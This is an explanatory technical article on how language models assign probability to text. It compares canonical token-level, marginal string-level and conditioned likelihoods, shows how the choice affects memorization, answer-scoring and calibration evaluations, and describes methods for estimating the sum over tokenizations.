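# Token-level and string-level likelihood in measuring what language models know

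## How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. A chatbot uses these probabilities to pick a likely next piece, appends it, and repeats. Researchers also use them to measure what a model knows. If a model gives the exact next sentence of a novel a far higher probability than a good guesser could justify, it has probably memorized the passage. If it gives the right answer to a chemistry question a higher probability than the wrong answers, it probably knows some chemistry.

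A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from one byte to several words long, and the same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. Token-level likelihood is the probability the model gives to the split its own software produces. String-level likelihood is the total probability of the text across all possible splits (a string is a sequence of characters). Evaluators nearly always compute the token-level number and then draw conclusions about the text. Some of those conclusions concern safety, so it matters which of them would change if evaluators used the string-level number.

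### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer that splits text into tokens from that list. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 248,077 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 200,061 for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. On English web text, a Qwen3.8 token covers about 4.4 bytes on average, and an unaccented letter takes up one byte.

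Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data. The vocabulary starts as the set of single characters. The algorithm then counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", which occurs three times, and replacing it with a new symbol d gives d c d d c. The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with e gives e d e.

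To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and replays the learned merges in the order in which it learned them. Sennrich and colleagues have a toy example with four merges, learned from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The word "lower" is not in the sample, but the merges still apply to it:

| Merge | "lower" afterwards |
|---|---|
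| (start) | l o w e r · |
| r and · | l o w e r· |
| l and o | lo w e r· |
| lo and w | low e r· |
| e and r· | low er· |

The result is two tokens, [low, er·]. The procedure is deterministic, so the same text always yields the same tokens. This output is the canonical tokenization of the text. Any other token sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical.

The priority of the merges determines the canonical tokenization, which need not be the shortest one or the one a linguist would choose. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has the tokens "Th" and "ing", but its tokenizer encodes "Thing" as [T, hing], an example from *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The tokenizer splits the nonsense word "Thinging" into three tokens, [T, hing, ing], although [Th, inging] would use only two.

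Current tokenizers differ from the toy one mainly in starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters, which ensures that they can encode any text. Merges usually stop at spaces, but some newer tokenizers allow merges across them, so a single token can contain several words.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. They are the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a whole sequence then follows from the chain rule of probability, as a product with one factor per token:

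$$p(v_1,\dots,v_n)=p(v_1)\times p(v_2\mid v_1)\times\cdots\times p(v_n\mid v_1,\dots,v_{n-1})$$

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding text, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. With 100 such tokens, the probability is about 0.0027%. A probability that looks tiny may therefore still be remarkably high for a text of that length.

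Computers handle very small numbers badly, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural and in bits when they are base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The 50-token passage has a log-likelihood of −5.27 nats, or −7.60 bits. Changing the unit rescales every score by the same factor and does not change their ranking, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) note in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*.

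A long text has a lower log-likelihood than a short one almost whatever it contains, and for this reason many evaluations report an average per token. Perplexity is the best-known version. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of documentation for a widely used software library, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(v_i\mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1})\Big)$$

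The passage above has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or 1.11. A model that spreads its probability evenly over Qwen3.8's vocabulary has a perplexity of 248,077 on every text. Lower perplexity means better prediction only between models with the same tokenizer, because if two models each spread their probability evenly, the one with the smaller vocabulary has the lower perplexity. The usual remedy is bits per byte, the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it removes less of the problem than people assume. Among untrained models on English web text, bits per byte still varies with vocabulary size, with the best score at around 24,000 tokens.

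To score an existing text, the evaluator feeds the whole text to the network once, without generating anything. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, and adds up these logarithms across the text. For "the orange cat", treating each word as one token, the evaluator adds the log probability of "orange" after "the" to that of "cat" after "the orange". Practitioners call this method teacher forcing, and one run of the network a forward pass.

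The resulting probability predicts how often the model would produce the text when generating. Cooper and colleagues scored a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* with Meta's Llama 1 30B, under a common setting in which the model samples each token from the 40 most likely. Given the opening, the rest of the sentence had a probability of 35.2%, so someone who repeatedly prompts the model with that opening should get the exact continuation about once in three attempts. Strictly, this is the frequency of the one token sequence that the evaluator fed in.

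### One string, many tokenizations

A program decodes tokens into text by joining them end to end. Encoding a text and then decoding the result returns the original text, so two different texts can never share a canonical tokenization, which makes encoding one-to-one. Decoding is many-to-one, so decoding an arbitrary token sequence and then encoding the resulting text may produce different tokens.

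*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates this with the word "Tokens". Llama 2's tokenizer encodes it as [Tok, ens], but [Tok, en, s] spells the same word, which has 52 tokenizations in all.

The number of possible tokenizations multiplies as the text grows. Even the toy vocabulary of Sennrich and colleagues, with its four merges, allows nine tokenizations of "lower": three ways to write "low" ([low], [lo, w] and [l, o, w]) times three ways to write the ending. Geh and colleagues count more than 10^267 for the abstract of their own paper under Llama 2's vocabulary. A text of 156 words with 52 tokenizations each would be enough to reach that number. One can count tokenizations without listing them by drawing the text as a graph, with a node at each position and an arrow for each token that fits there, and adding up the paths from start to end.

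Ordinary training includes none of these alternatives, because the developer runs the tokenizer over the training text and the tokenizer produces only canonical sequences. (A few models are trained on deliberately varied tokenizations.) The alternatives still get positive probability, and the immediate reason is softmax. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets a positive probability at every step, and the probability of any sequence is a product of these positive numbers. Training lowers the probability of tokens that did not come next, but the effect weakens as that probability approaches zero, so it never reaches zero.

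The network does not contain a copy of the merge list either. GPT-2's tokenizer merges "t" and "he" into "the" whenever it can, so the network has to learn that rule from the pair's absence in its training data. It has to do the same for an enormous number of other pairs, and it learns a good approximation. Geh and colleagues found that nearly all the probability Llama 2 assigns to "Tokens" falls on [Tok, ens], with a tiny remainder spread across the 51 alternative tokenizations.

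Non-canonical sequences are also meaningful to the model. Many consist of short tokens that are common elsewhere in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that, with Qwen3.8's tokenizer, single-byte tokens make up 18% of the tokens in English web text and 31% in computer code. Most of these are digits and punctuation marks, so the figures are weaker evidence about single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its experiments suggest that models capture the meaning of non-canonically tokenized text but treat it as though it contained misspellings.

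The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, and the canonical one contributes only part of that sum. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines the probability of a byte string this way. Evaluations mostly ignore the difference. Geh and colleagues observe that it has become common to use the canonical sequence's probability as the probability of the text, including when computing perplexity.

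### Where evaluations read likelihoods

Four kinds of measurement depend on these scores. Memorization tests give a model the opening of a document from its training data and compute the probability of the true continuation. Answer scoring ranks the candidate answers to a test question by likelihood and grades the model on the highest-ranked one. Calibration studies compare the probabilities a model gives its answers with how often those answers are correct. Answers given a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. Perplexity checks for dangerous knowledge measure a model's perplexity on text about a hazardous subject and treat low perplexity as a sign that the model has learned the material.

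Instead of using likelihoods, an evaluator can have the model write an answer and grade that. LM Evaluation Harness, a standard software package for running benchmarks, supports both approaches. Anyone who adds a model to it has to supply two functions that return log-likelihoods and one that generates text.

Evaluators choose an approach mostly according to the kind of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, scores base models (those not trained to follow instructions) by the log-probability of each candidate answer, adjusted for its length in bytes. Models that do follow instructions write out an answer, and the paper recommends this format for most uses. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, instead chooses the method by whether a model's weights are open. It ranks options by log-likelihood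 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reads generated text from closed models because their probabilities are unavailable. Calibration work on open models also still uses likelihoods. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for example, computes its calibration errors from the log-likelihoods of the answer options.

Memorization research makes the heaviest use of likelihoods. Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes the same probability in a single forward pass, and finds that Llama 1 13B would reproduce the continuation of one *Gatsby* passage about one time in seven. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also uses the log-probability of the true continuation. It argues that this is better than checking the model's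 output, because a continuation can have a high probability and still not appear when the model always picks the most likely next token.

When generated text is graded, its tokenization does not affect the score. [Tok, ens] and [Tok, en, s] both produce the text "Tokens", so the share of samples that contain a given answer estimates a string-level probability. The choice between token-level and string-level likelihood therefore matters much more for base models, open-weight models and memorization studies than for the headline benchmark results of commercial chatbots.

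Outsiders often can't choose which likelihood to measure in a closed model, because they depend on the log-probabilities the service returns. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates which commercial services return them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens per position, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log-probabilities, but Gemini models from 3.0 Pro onwards do not. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

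Even a service that returns log-probabilities may return them only for tokens the model has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) encountered this limit with GPT-4o, which could not be used to score supplied text. The study instead asked the model a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer. This method shows which of the two words is more probable, but it cannot give the likelihood of a paragraph under one tokenization or the sum over all tokenizations.

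## Canonical, marginal and conditioned probability of a string

An evaluator who wants to score a text with a single number can use any of three probabilities. Let $s$ be the text, $\tau(s)$ its canonical tokenization, and $p(t)$ the probability the model gives to a complete token sequence $t$, including the end-of-text marker.

The canonical probability is the usual token-level score, the probability of a single sequence:

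$$p_{\text{can}}(s)=p(\tau(s))$$

The marginal probability is the string-level score. It adds up every sequence that decodes to the text:

$$p_{\text{marg}}(s)=\sum_{t\text{ decodes to }s}p(t)$$

("Marginal" is the statistician's word for a total over a variable that is of no interest, here the way the text happens to be split.)

The conditioned probability is the canonical probability divided by the canonicality rate $Z$, which is the chance that a whole token sequence sampled from the model is canonical:

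$$p_{\text{cond}}(s)=\frac{p_{\text{can}}(s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s}p_{\text{can}}(s)$$

If a model produced only canonical sequences, $Z$ would be 1 and the three probabilities would agree on every text. They differ because softmax gives every sequence, including non-canonical ones, a probability above zero.

### The string "cab"

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a vocabulary small enough to work through by hand: a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. With this vocabulary, "cab" has four tokenizations, and the canonical one is the single token [cab]. The probabilities below are invented.

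| Tokenization | Probability |
|---|---|
| [cab] (canonical) | 0.20 |
| [ca, b] | 0.02 |
| [c, ab] | 0.01 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.005 |
| Sum | 0.235 |

The canonical probability is 0.20 and the marginal probability is 0.235. Dividing the canonical probability by the marginal gives the canonical share, 0.851. The marginal gap is log2(0.235/0.20), or 0.23 bits. The gap is never negative, because the marginal probability is the sum of the canonical probability and the probabilities of the other tokenizations, which are all positive. For the same reason, adding up only some of the tokenizations' probabilities gives a lower bound on the marginal, as Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues note in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025).

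The table alone does not give the conditioned probability, because $Z$ depends on every text the model might produce. If $Z$ is 0.9, the conditioned probability of "cab" is 0.20/0.9, or 0.222, a little below the marginal. If $Z$ is 0.8, it is 0.25, which is above the marginal. The conditioned probability is higher than the marginal exactly when the text's canonical share exceeds $Z$, which is the average canonical share of the texts the model generates.

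Any of the three probabilities can be normalized by length as a separate step. Chirkova and colleagues report bits per character for both the canonical and the marginal probability, which for "cab" would be 0.77 and 0.70. Averaging per token does not work for the marginal probability, because a string's tokenizations can differ in length, and those of "cab" have between one and three tokens. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) divides by the number of words instead.

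To sum over paraphrases, someone has to decide which different strings count as the same. The four sequences in the table don't require that decision, because they all spell "cab" and the vocabulary alone determines what belongs in the sum. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) treats a mild case, the sentence "Hale cited Levy" typed with either one space or three before the last word. The words are the same but the strings are not, so the probability of the words is a sum over strings. An evaluator can do both sums, first adding the probabilities of each string's tokenizations and then adding the totals for the strings.

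### The case for the marginal

Cao and Rimell argue that evaluators should report the marginal probability. Their first premise is that a model scores only token sequences, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell it, and the canonical score approximates that sum.

Marginal probability is hard to dispute as a description of a model's output, because the reader gets the same text whichever tokenization was sampled. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate a sentence into German, and it produced the identical translation once in 26 tokens and once in 28. A canonical score can count at most one of those two outputs. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues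 (2025) define the probability of a string as the chance that a sampled token sequence decodes to it, and they call it incorrect to assess a string by its canonical tokenization alone.

Cao and Rimell next assume that the canonical tokenization, which is only the tokenizer's output, may be a poor one. They regard a tokenizer as a weak language model that selects splits that make the text probable or short, with little regard to context. It might split "unionizable" as union-izable or as un-ion-izable, and only the first fits a sentence about labour law. It should do worst on text unlike the text it was built from. Their tokenizer gave each split a probability, so they could measure how uncertain it was about each document. Documents with more uncertainty tended to have larger marginal gaps (rank correlation 0.57 in English and 0.49 in German).

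From this they conclude that a canonical score reflects both the model and the tokenizer, so a text can score badly either because the model predicts it badly or because the tokenizer split it badly. Summing the probability over all the splits removes the effect of the tokenizer's choice, which in their view gives a better measure of the model's true capability.

This last step is the weakest, because summing removes the tokenizer's choice at scoring time but not its effect on training. The tokenizer supplied the vocabulary and the only splits the model learned from. Cao and Rimell measured the average loss (negative log probability) on words that occur several times in a document. On held-out news text, it was 4.19 at a word's first occurrence, 2.59 when the word came back with the same tokenization, and 16.69 when it came back with a different one. The non-canonical terms in the sum carry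 this penalty, so the marginal is not the score that a model without a tokenizer would have given. Cao and Rimell acknowledge that this sensitivity is a problem for their proposal.

The argument works better for an older family of models. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, describes models that treat the split into tokens as a hidden variable and sum over the possible splits in both training and testing. With a vocabulary containing "cat", "at" and "foster cat", such a model learns from every way of splitting "my foster cat", so training improves the sum itself. If a model was trained only on canonical sequences, an evaluator computes the sum afterwards.

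### The case for conditioning

In their paper on canonical byte-pair encodings, Vieira and colleagues start from the same sum but propose removing the probability that the model puts on non-canonical sequences. Those sequences never occur in the training text, so any probability on them is a mistake and leaves less for sequences that do occur.

They object that the canonical score does not define a probability distribution over texts. The canonical probabilities of all possible texts sum to $Z$, and the remaining $1-Z$ belongs to non-canonical sequences. Dividing every score by $Z$ makes the total 1 and gives the conditioned probability, which is the probability of the text given that the model's output is canonical. This is also the only correction that removes the non-canonical sequences and preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two canonical ones.

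Because $Z$ is the same for every text, conditioning doesn't change how a model ranks texts. With $Z$ at 0.9, "cab" goes from 0.200 to 0.222 and a text at 0.100 goes to 0.111, so the log-probability of each rises by 0.15 bits. Vieira and colleagues' main guarantee follows from this uniform gain. They measure how far the model is from the true distribution of token sequences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits the model needs to encode a real text. Every real text is canonical, so conditioning reduces the bits needed for each one by exactly $-\log_2 Z$, and the divergence falls by the same amount. Across six models, the reduction was between about 0.8 and 2 bits per text, on texts that took 160 to 370 bits to encode.

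Marginalizing and conditioning both raise every canonical score by construction, because marginalizing adds positive terms and conditioning divides by a number below 1. An improvement over the canonical score is therefore no reason to prefer conditioning to marginalizing. The guarantee does not settle which of the two is better, because it concerns token sequences. Chatzi and colleagues, who independently proved a similar result, point out that it need not hold for strings.

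The definitions show what decides the matter. For any text, the marginal log score exceeds the conditioned one by

$$\log_2 p_{\text{marg}}(s)-\log_2 p_{\text{cond}}(s)=\text{gap}(s)-(-\log_2 Z)$$

Averaged over real texts, the marginal fits better than the conditioned probability if the mean gap is larger than $-\log_2 Z$, and worse if it is smaller. For "cab" with $Z = 0.9$, the marginal fits better, because the gap is 0.23 bits and conditioning gives only 0.15 bits. Which one fits real text better has to be measured, and the result can differ between collections of texts.

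There is also some evidence that non-canonical probability is useful. Geh and colleagues found that using it improved accuracy on question-answering datasets across a range of open models, even where there was little of it. Chatzi and colleagues tested how generated text changes when a program blocks every non-canonical token during generation. Among German translations that had become non-canonical, quality went from 0.72 to 0.70 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen. These differences are close to the margins of error, so they don't prove that blocking the tokens reduces quality, but there is no sign that it improves quality either.

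That experiment used a substitute for conditioning that takes less computation. It rescales the remaining probabilities at every step, so the total correction varies from text to text, an effect Vieira and colleagues call warping. Unlike division by $Z$, warping can change which of two texts scores higher. The substitute fitted Wikipedia text better than exact conditioning did for five of their six models, but it fitted newspaper text worse for all six.

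Both sides would agree about an ideal model. In *The Foundations of Tokenization*, Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) work out when a model can soundly learn a distribution over strings by learning one over tokens. The essential condition is that encoding and then decoding preserves the distribution of texts, which holds for a tokenizer that always gives back the text it encoded. As the token probabilities of a model with such a tokenizer approach the true ones, the non-canonical share goes to zero and all three quantities converge on the true probability of the text. The dispute is over how to interpret an imperfect model. The marginal describes the model as it is, mistakes included, while conditioning describes a corrected model that may not be in use. Largely the same researchers could therefore defend the marginal in one 2025 paper and conditioning in another without contradicting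 themselves.

### Which of them is "what the model knows"

It depends on what "knows" is supposed to mean. If the concern is that a model will emit a particular text, such as a memorized page of a novel, the marginal is the right quantity. The person who receives the page sees characters, and its tokenization makes no difference to the harm. (Sampling settings matter as well. If the program picks only from the 40 most likely tokens, the sum has to use the probabilities under that rule.)

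The canonical probability is the better measure of how well a model has fitted its training data, because it is the quantity that training raises. Conditioning adds the same constant to every text's log-probability, so it doesn't change which texts the model appears to have learned best.

Neither number is knowledge in the everyday sense of the word. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) make this point about grammar. In their analysis, a sentence's probability depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to want to say it. GPT-2 gives the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. The researchers tested 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. As they predicted, probability separated grammatical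 from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not matched for meaning. Within matched pairs, the difference in log probability correlated with the difference in human judgments.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates a model's competence in its distribution over strings and treats its responses to prompts as performance, which can fall short of competence. This view is more compatible with the previous paper's than it first appears, because the distribution can contain information that no single score reveals. Comparing well-matched strings is one way to extract that information. Both papers are about grammar, so applying their arguments to facts takes a further step, but the same difficulty plainly arises. A true sentence about an obscure reaction may have a low probability because few people would ever write it.

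None of the three, then, can be called the probability of a string for every purpose. Kiegeland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about studies that use language models to predict how long people take to read. They want researchers to choose the unit of analysis to suit the question and to treat tokenization as an implementation detail. Evaluators mostly use the canonical score because it is their software's default, and it would be useful for them to know when another choice would have changed their conclusions.

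### When the choice can change a verdict

If $L(s)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the canonical probability and $G(s)$ is the marginal gap in bits, then the marginal log score is $L(s)+G(s)$.

Take an evaluator who calls a passage memorized when its log score reaches a fixed threshold $\theta$. The canonical and marginal scores give different verdicts only if the threshold lies inside the gap:

$$L(s)<\theta\le L(s)+G(s)$$

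For "cab", switching from canonical to marginal probability changes the answer only if the threshold is above 0.20 and no higher than 0.235. The switch can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. At a fixed threshold, canonical scoring can therefore miss a text that the model is likely to emit, but it cannot wrongly flag one that the model is unlikely to emit.

The choice between canonical and marginal probability matters more when the gap between them is large and the score is not averaged over length. Vieira and colleagues mention a short Wikipedia text about the actor Robert Boulter for which GPT-2's canonical share was only 2.7%, a gap of 5.2 bits or a factor of 37. A passage with a gap like that could have a canonical probability of 1 in 3,000 and a marginal probability above 1 in 100, so a test with a threshold between them would give a different result depending on which was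 used. Averaging over length divides both the score and the gap by the length, so 5.2 bits over that text's roughly 170 characters becomes 0.03 bits per character.

Comparing two strings is more forgiving. Suppose string A beats string B by a margin of $m=L(A)-L(B)$ bits on the canonical score. On the marginal score the margin becomes

$$m+G(A)-G(B)$$

and the order reverses only if B's gap exceeds A's by more than $m$. In the toy vocabulary, "bac" has just one tokenization, [b, a, c], so its gap is zero. If its probability is 0.21, it beats "cab" by 0.07 bits on the canonical score and loses on the marginal, 0.21 to 0.235. If its probability is 0.24, it wins both ways. Two strings with enormous gaps keep their order as long as the gaps are about equal. Pairs that differ in a word or two share most of their text, so much of their gaps should cancel, which is one more reason to prefer such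 pairs.

Conditioning has simpler effects. It adds the constant $-\log_2 Z$ to every log score, so it can push a text over a fixed threshold but cannot reverse a comparison between two texts. The exceptions are cases where the adjustment differs between scores. Per-byte averages divide the constant by the text's length, so a short text gains more per byte than a long one. When an evaluator scores answers to a prompt, the adjustment depends on the probability that the model's continuation of that prompt is canonical, which is the same for all answers to one question but differs between questions. The adjustment also differs between models because each has its own $Z$.

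Many evaluations have no fixed threshold and take one from control texts, for example texts the model cannot have seen in training. Changing the score then moves the threshold too. If the threshold is the controls' average log score, it rises by their average gap $\bar G$, and the tested text's lead over it becomes

$$L(s)-\theta+G(s)-\bar G$$

If the threshold is a percentile of the controls' scores, summing over tokenizations raises it by an amount between the smallest and largest gaps among the controls. Dividing by $Z$ has no effect if the scores are totals, since it shifts the text and the controls equally. Summing over tokenizations also has no effect if the text and its controls have similar gaps, even large ones. It may distort a comparison between unlike texts, such as a chemistry paper full of compound names and controls in everyday prose, because Chirkova and colleagues found larger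 gaps in text with long, complex words.

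## Computing the sum over tokenizations

For text longer than a few words, the marginal probability has too many terms to add up in full. Researchers either estimate it from a sample of tokenizations or add up only the terms they expect to be largest. Both approaches often underestimate it, which matters when an evaluator uses the result to rule something out.

### The lattice

The graph for counting tokenizations is called a lattice. Its nodes are positions in the text, and its arrows are tokens. For the string "cab" and its toy vocabulary, the nodes are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The arrow for c runs from 0 to 1, ca from 0 to 2, cab from 0 to 3, a from 1 to 2, ab from 1 to 3, and b from 2 to 3. Every path from 0 to 3 is a tokenization of "cab".

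A program can count the paths by working backwards. From node 2 there is one way to finish (b), and from node 1 there are two (ab, or a and then b). From node 0 there are four, one starting with cab, one with ca and two with c. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

If every token had a fixed probability, the same procedure could add up probabilities by multiplying along the arrows and adding at the nodes. With some extra nodes, it also works for a model in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token. But in a neural language model, a token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The table breaks the invented probabilities for "cab" into steps, assuming the model always ends the text once "cab" is complete.

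| Tokenization | Step by step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| [ca, b] | 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| [c, ab] | 0.10 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.005 |

The final b has a probability of 0.4 after [ca] but 0.25 after [c, a]. Both paths go through node 2, but the program can't merge them there because the probability of b differs between them. It has to compute every path separately, which is feasible for four paths but not for 10^267.

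### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Geh and colleagues proved that a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Deciding whether a text has any tokenization with a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Computing the sum over all tokenizations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in that class.

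Their proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". For a problem with n variables and K conditions, Geh and colleagues write "abc" n times and then "d" K times. The vocabulary is a, ab, bc, c and d, so each "abc" splits either as [a, bc], which stands for true, or as [ab, c], which stands for false. A tokenization of the string therefore encodes a choice for every variable.

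They then define a model that checks the conditions. It gives the d for a condition a probability of 0.9 if the earlier splits satisfy that condition and 0.025 if they don't. A tokenization that satisfies every condition is at least 36 times as probable as one that fails any of them, so finding the most probable tokenization solves the puzzle. For the marginal, they change these probabilities so that the failing tokenizations together add almost nothing to the sum. The sum is then very nearly a known constant times the number of solutions, so computing it amounts to counting the solutions. Even a rough estimate would be hard to guarantee, because the sum is many times larger with one solution than with none.

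The proofs assume that some language model can produce any pattern of next-token probabilities, including one that checks logic puzzles. A trained model scoring a newspaper article is a very different case. A few tokenizations usually hold nearly all the probability, and they may be easy to find. Geh and colleagues searched for a tokenization more probable than the canonical one, dropping any partial sequence whose probability fell below the canonical one's. On their test sentence, the search always returned the canonical tokenization, although the time it took grew exponentially with length. The marginal can also be hard to compute exactly and still lie very close to the canonical probability, which is easy to compute.

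### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a sum from a random sample of its terms. The program draws tokenizations of the text $s$ from a distribution $q$, called the proposal, which it can sample from. It divides each one's probability under the model by its probability under the proposal, and averages the results over $N$ draws:

$$p_{\text{marg}}(s)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(t_i)}{q(t_i\mid s)},\qquad t_i\sim q$$

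The division corrects for how often the proposal samples each tokenization. If $q$ can produce every tokenization of the text, the estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the marginal.

If the program sampled from the language model itself, nearly every draw would spell a different text and have to be discarded. The ideal proposal picks each tokenization with probability equal to its share of the marginal. The ratio $p(t)/q(t\mid s)$ is then the same for every tokenization, so a single draw gives the exact marginal. Since computing those shares requires already knowing the marginal, researchers use proposals they hope are close to the ideal.

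Cao and Rimell sampled tokenizations from a unigram tokenizer, which gives every token a fixed score, so the lattice procedure works and sampling needs no calls to the language model. However, the tokenizer may split the same name in two different ways within one document, and the language model gives such tokenizations much lower probability. Cao and Rimell therefore also tried sampling one split for each distinct word and using it throughout the document. This leaves inconsistent tokenizations out of the sum, but they contribute little, and the estimates improved. Even so, when they summed the tokenizer's 128 most probable tokenizations of scientific abstracts, only about five contributed significantly. The method also needs a tokenizer that assigns probabilities, which byte-pair encoding does not.

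Chirkova and colleagues used the language model to build a proposal that works with any tokenizer. Their program cuts the text into blocks, roughly one per word. For each block it lists up to 128 tokenizations, starting with those that have the fewest tokens, and has the model score each one given the tokens chosen so far. It then picks one with probability proportional to its score and moves on to the next block. If the whole text were a single block, this would be the ideal proposal, and every draw for "cab" would return 0.235. Larger blocks give better estimates but take more computation.

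They checked the method on seven strings short enough to sum exactly. For "Did organgatuangs fly", the canonical score differed from the exact value by 0.024 bits per character, and the estimate differed by 0.0007. But when the maximum block size was shorter than some canonical tokens, the program cut through those tokens and could never draw the canonical tokenization. With that setting, the estimated marginal failed to exceed the canonical probability for 38% of the Urdu texts, although the true sum must exceed it.

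Geh and colleagues used one-step look-ahead, which doesn't require listing the tokenizations. At each step, the program takes the model's next-token probabilities, zeroes those for tokens that don't fit the text, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and draws a token.

For "cab", the tokens that fit at the start are cab (0.20), c (0.10) and ca (0.05), which add up to 0.35. After rescaling, the program picks cab 57% of the time, c 29% and ca 14%. After ca, only b fits, with probability 0.4. After c, both a (0.2) and ab (0.1) fit, for a total of 0.3, so the program picks a in two cases out of three, and then b, with probability 0.25. The value a draw returns is the product of the totals that survived at each step:

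| Draw | How often | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 57% | 0.35 |
| [ca, b] | 14% | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| [c, ab] | 10% | 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 |
| [c, a, b] | 19% | 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.026 |

No draw returns 0.235, but the average weighted by frequency is exactly 0.235. The table also shows that the proposal picks [c, a, b] 19% of the time, although that tokenization holds only 2% of the marginal, because it chooses a without accounting for how improbable the following b will be. On a longer text, such mismatches multiply from step to step, and the returned values vary more.

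### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

An unbiased estimator can be too low in most runs if it is far too high in a few. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate only the non-canonical part of the sum for "cab", which is 0.035, and counts canonical draws as zero. Then 57% of look-ahead draws return 0 and another 19% return 0.026, so about three in four are too low. The remaining 24% return 0.105 or 0.14, three or four times the correct value, which brings the average up to 0.035.

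Taking more draws doesn't always fix this. If half of a text's marginal probability comes from one tokenization that the proposal picks on average once in 10,000 draws, a run of 1,000 draws will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimate will then be roughly half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low. If the run draws that tokenization once, the estimate will be about five and a half times the true value.

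Taking the logarithm introduces a bias, since the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. For "cab", the log of a single look-ahead draw averages −2.58 bits, which is below both the true log marginal of −2.09 and the canonical score of −2.32. Averaging many draws before taking the logarithm shrinks this bias but doesn't remove it. Cao and Rimell used 128 draws per document, and with plain sampling their estimated marginal was still below the canonical probability on eight of nine text collections.

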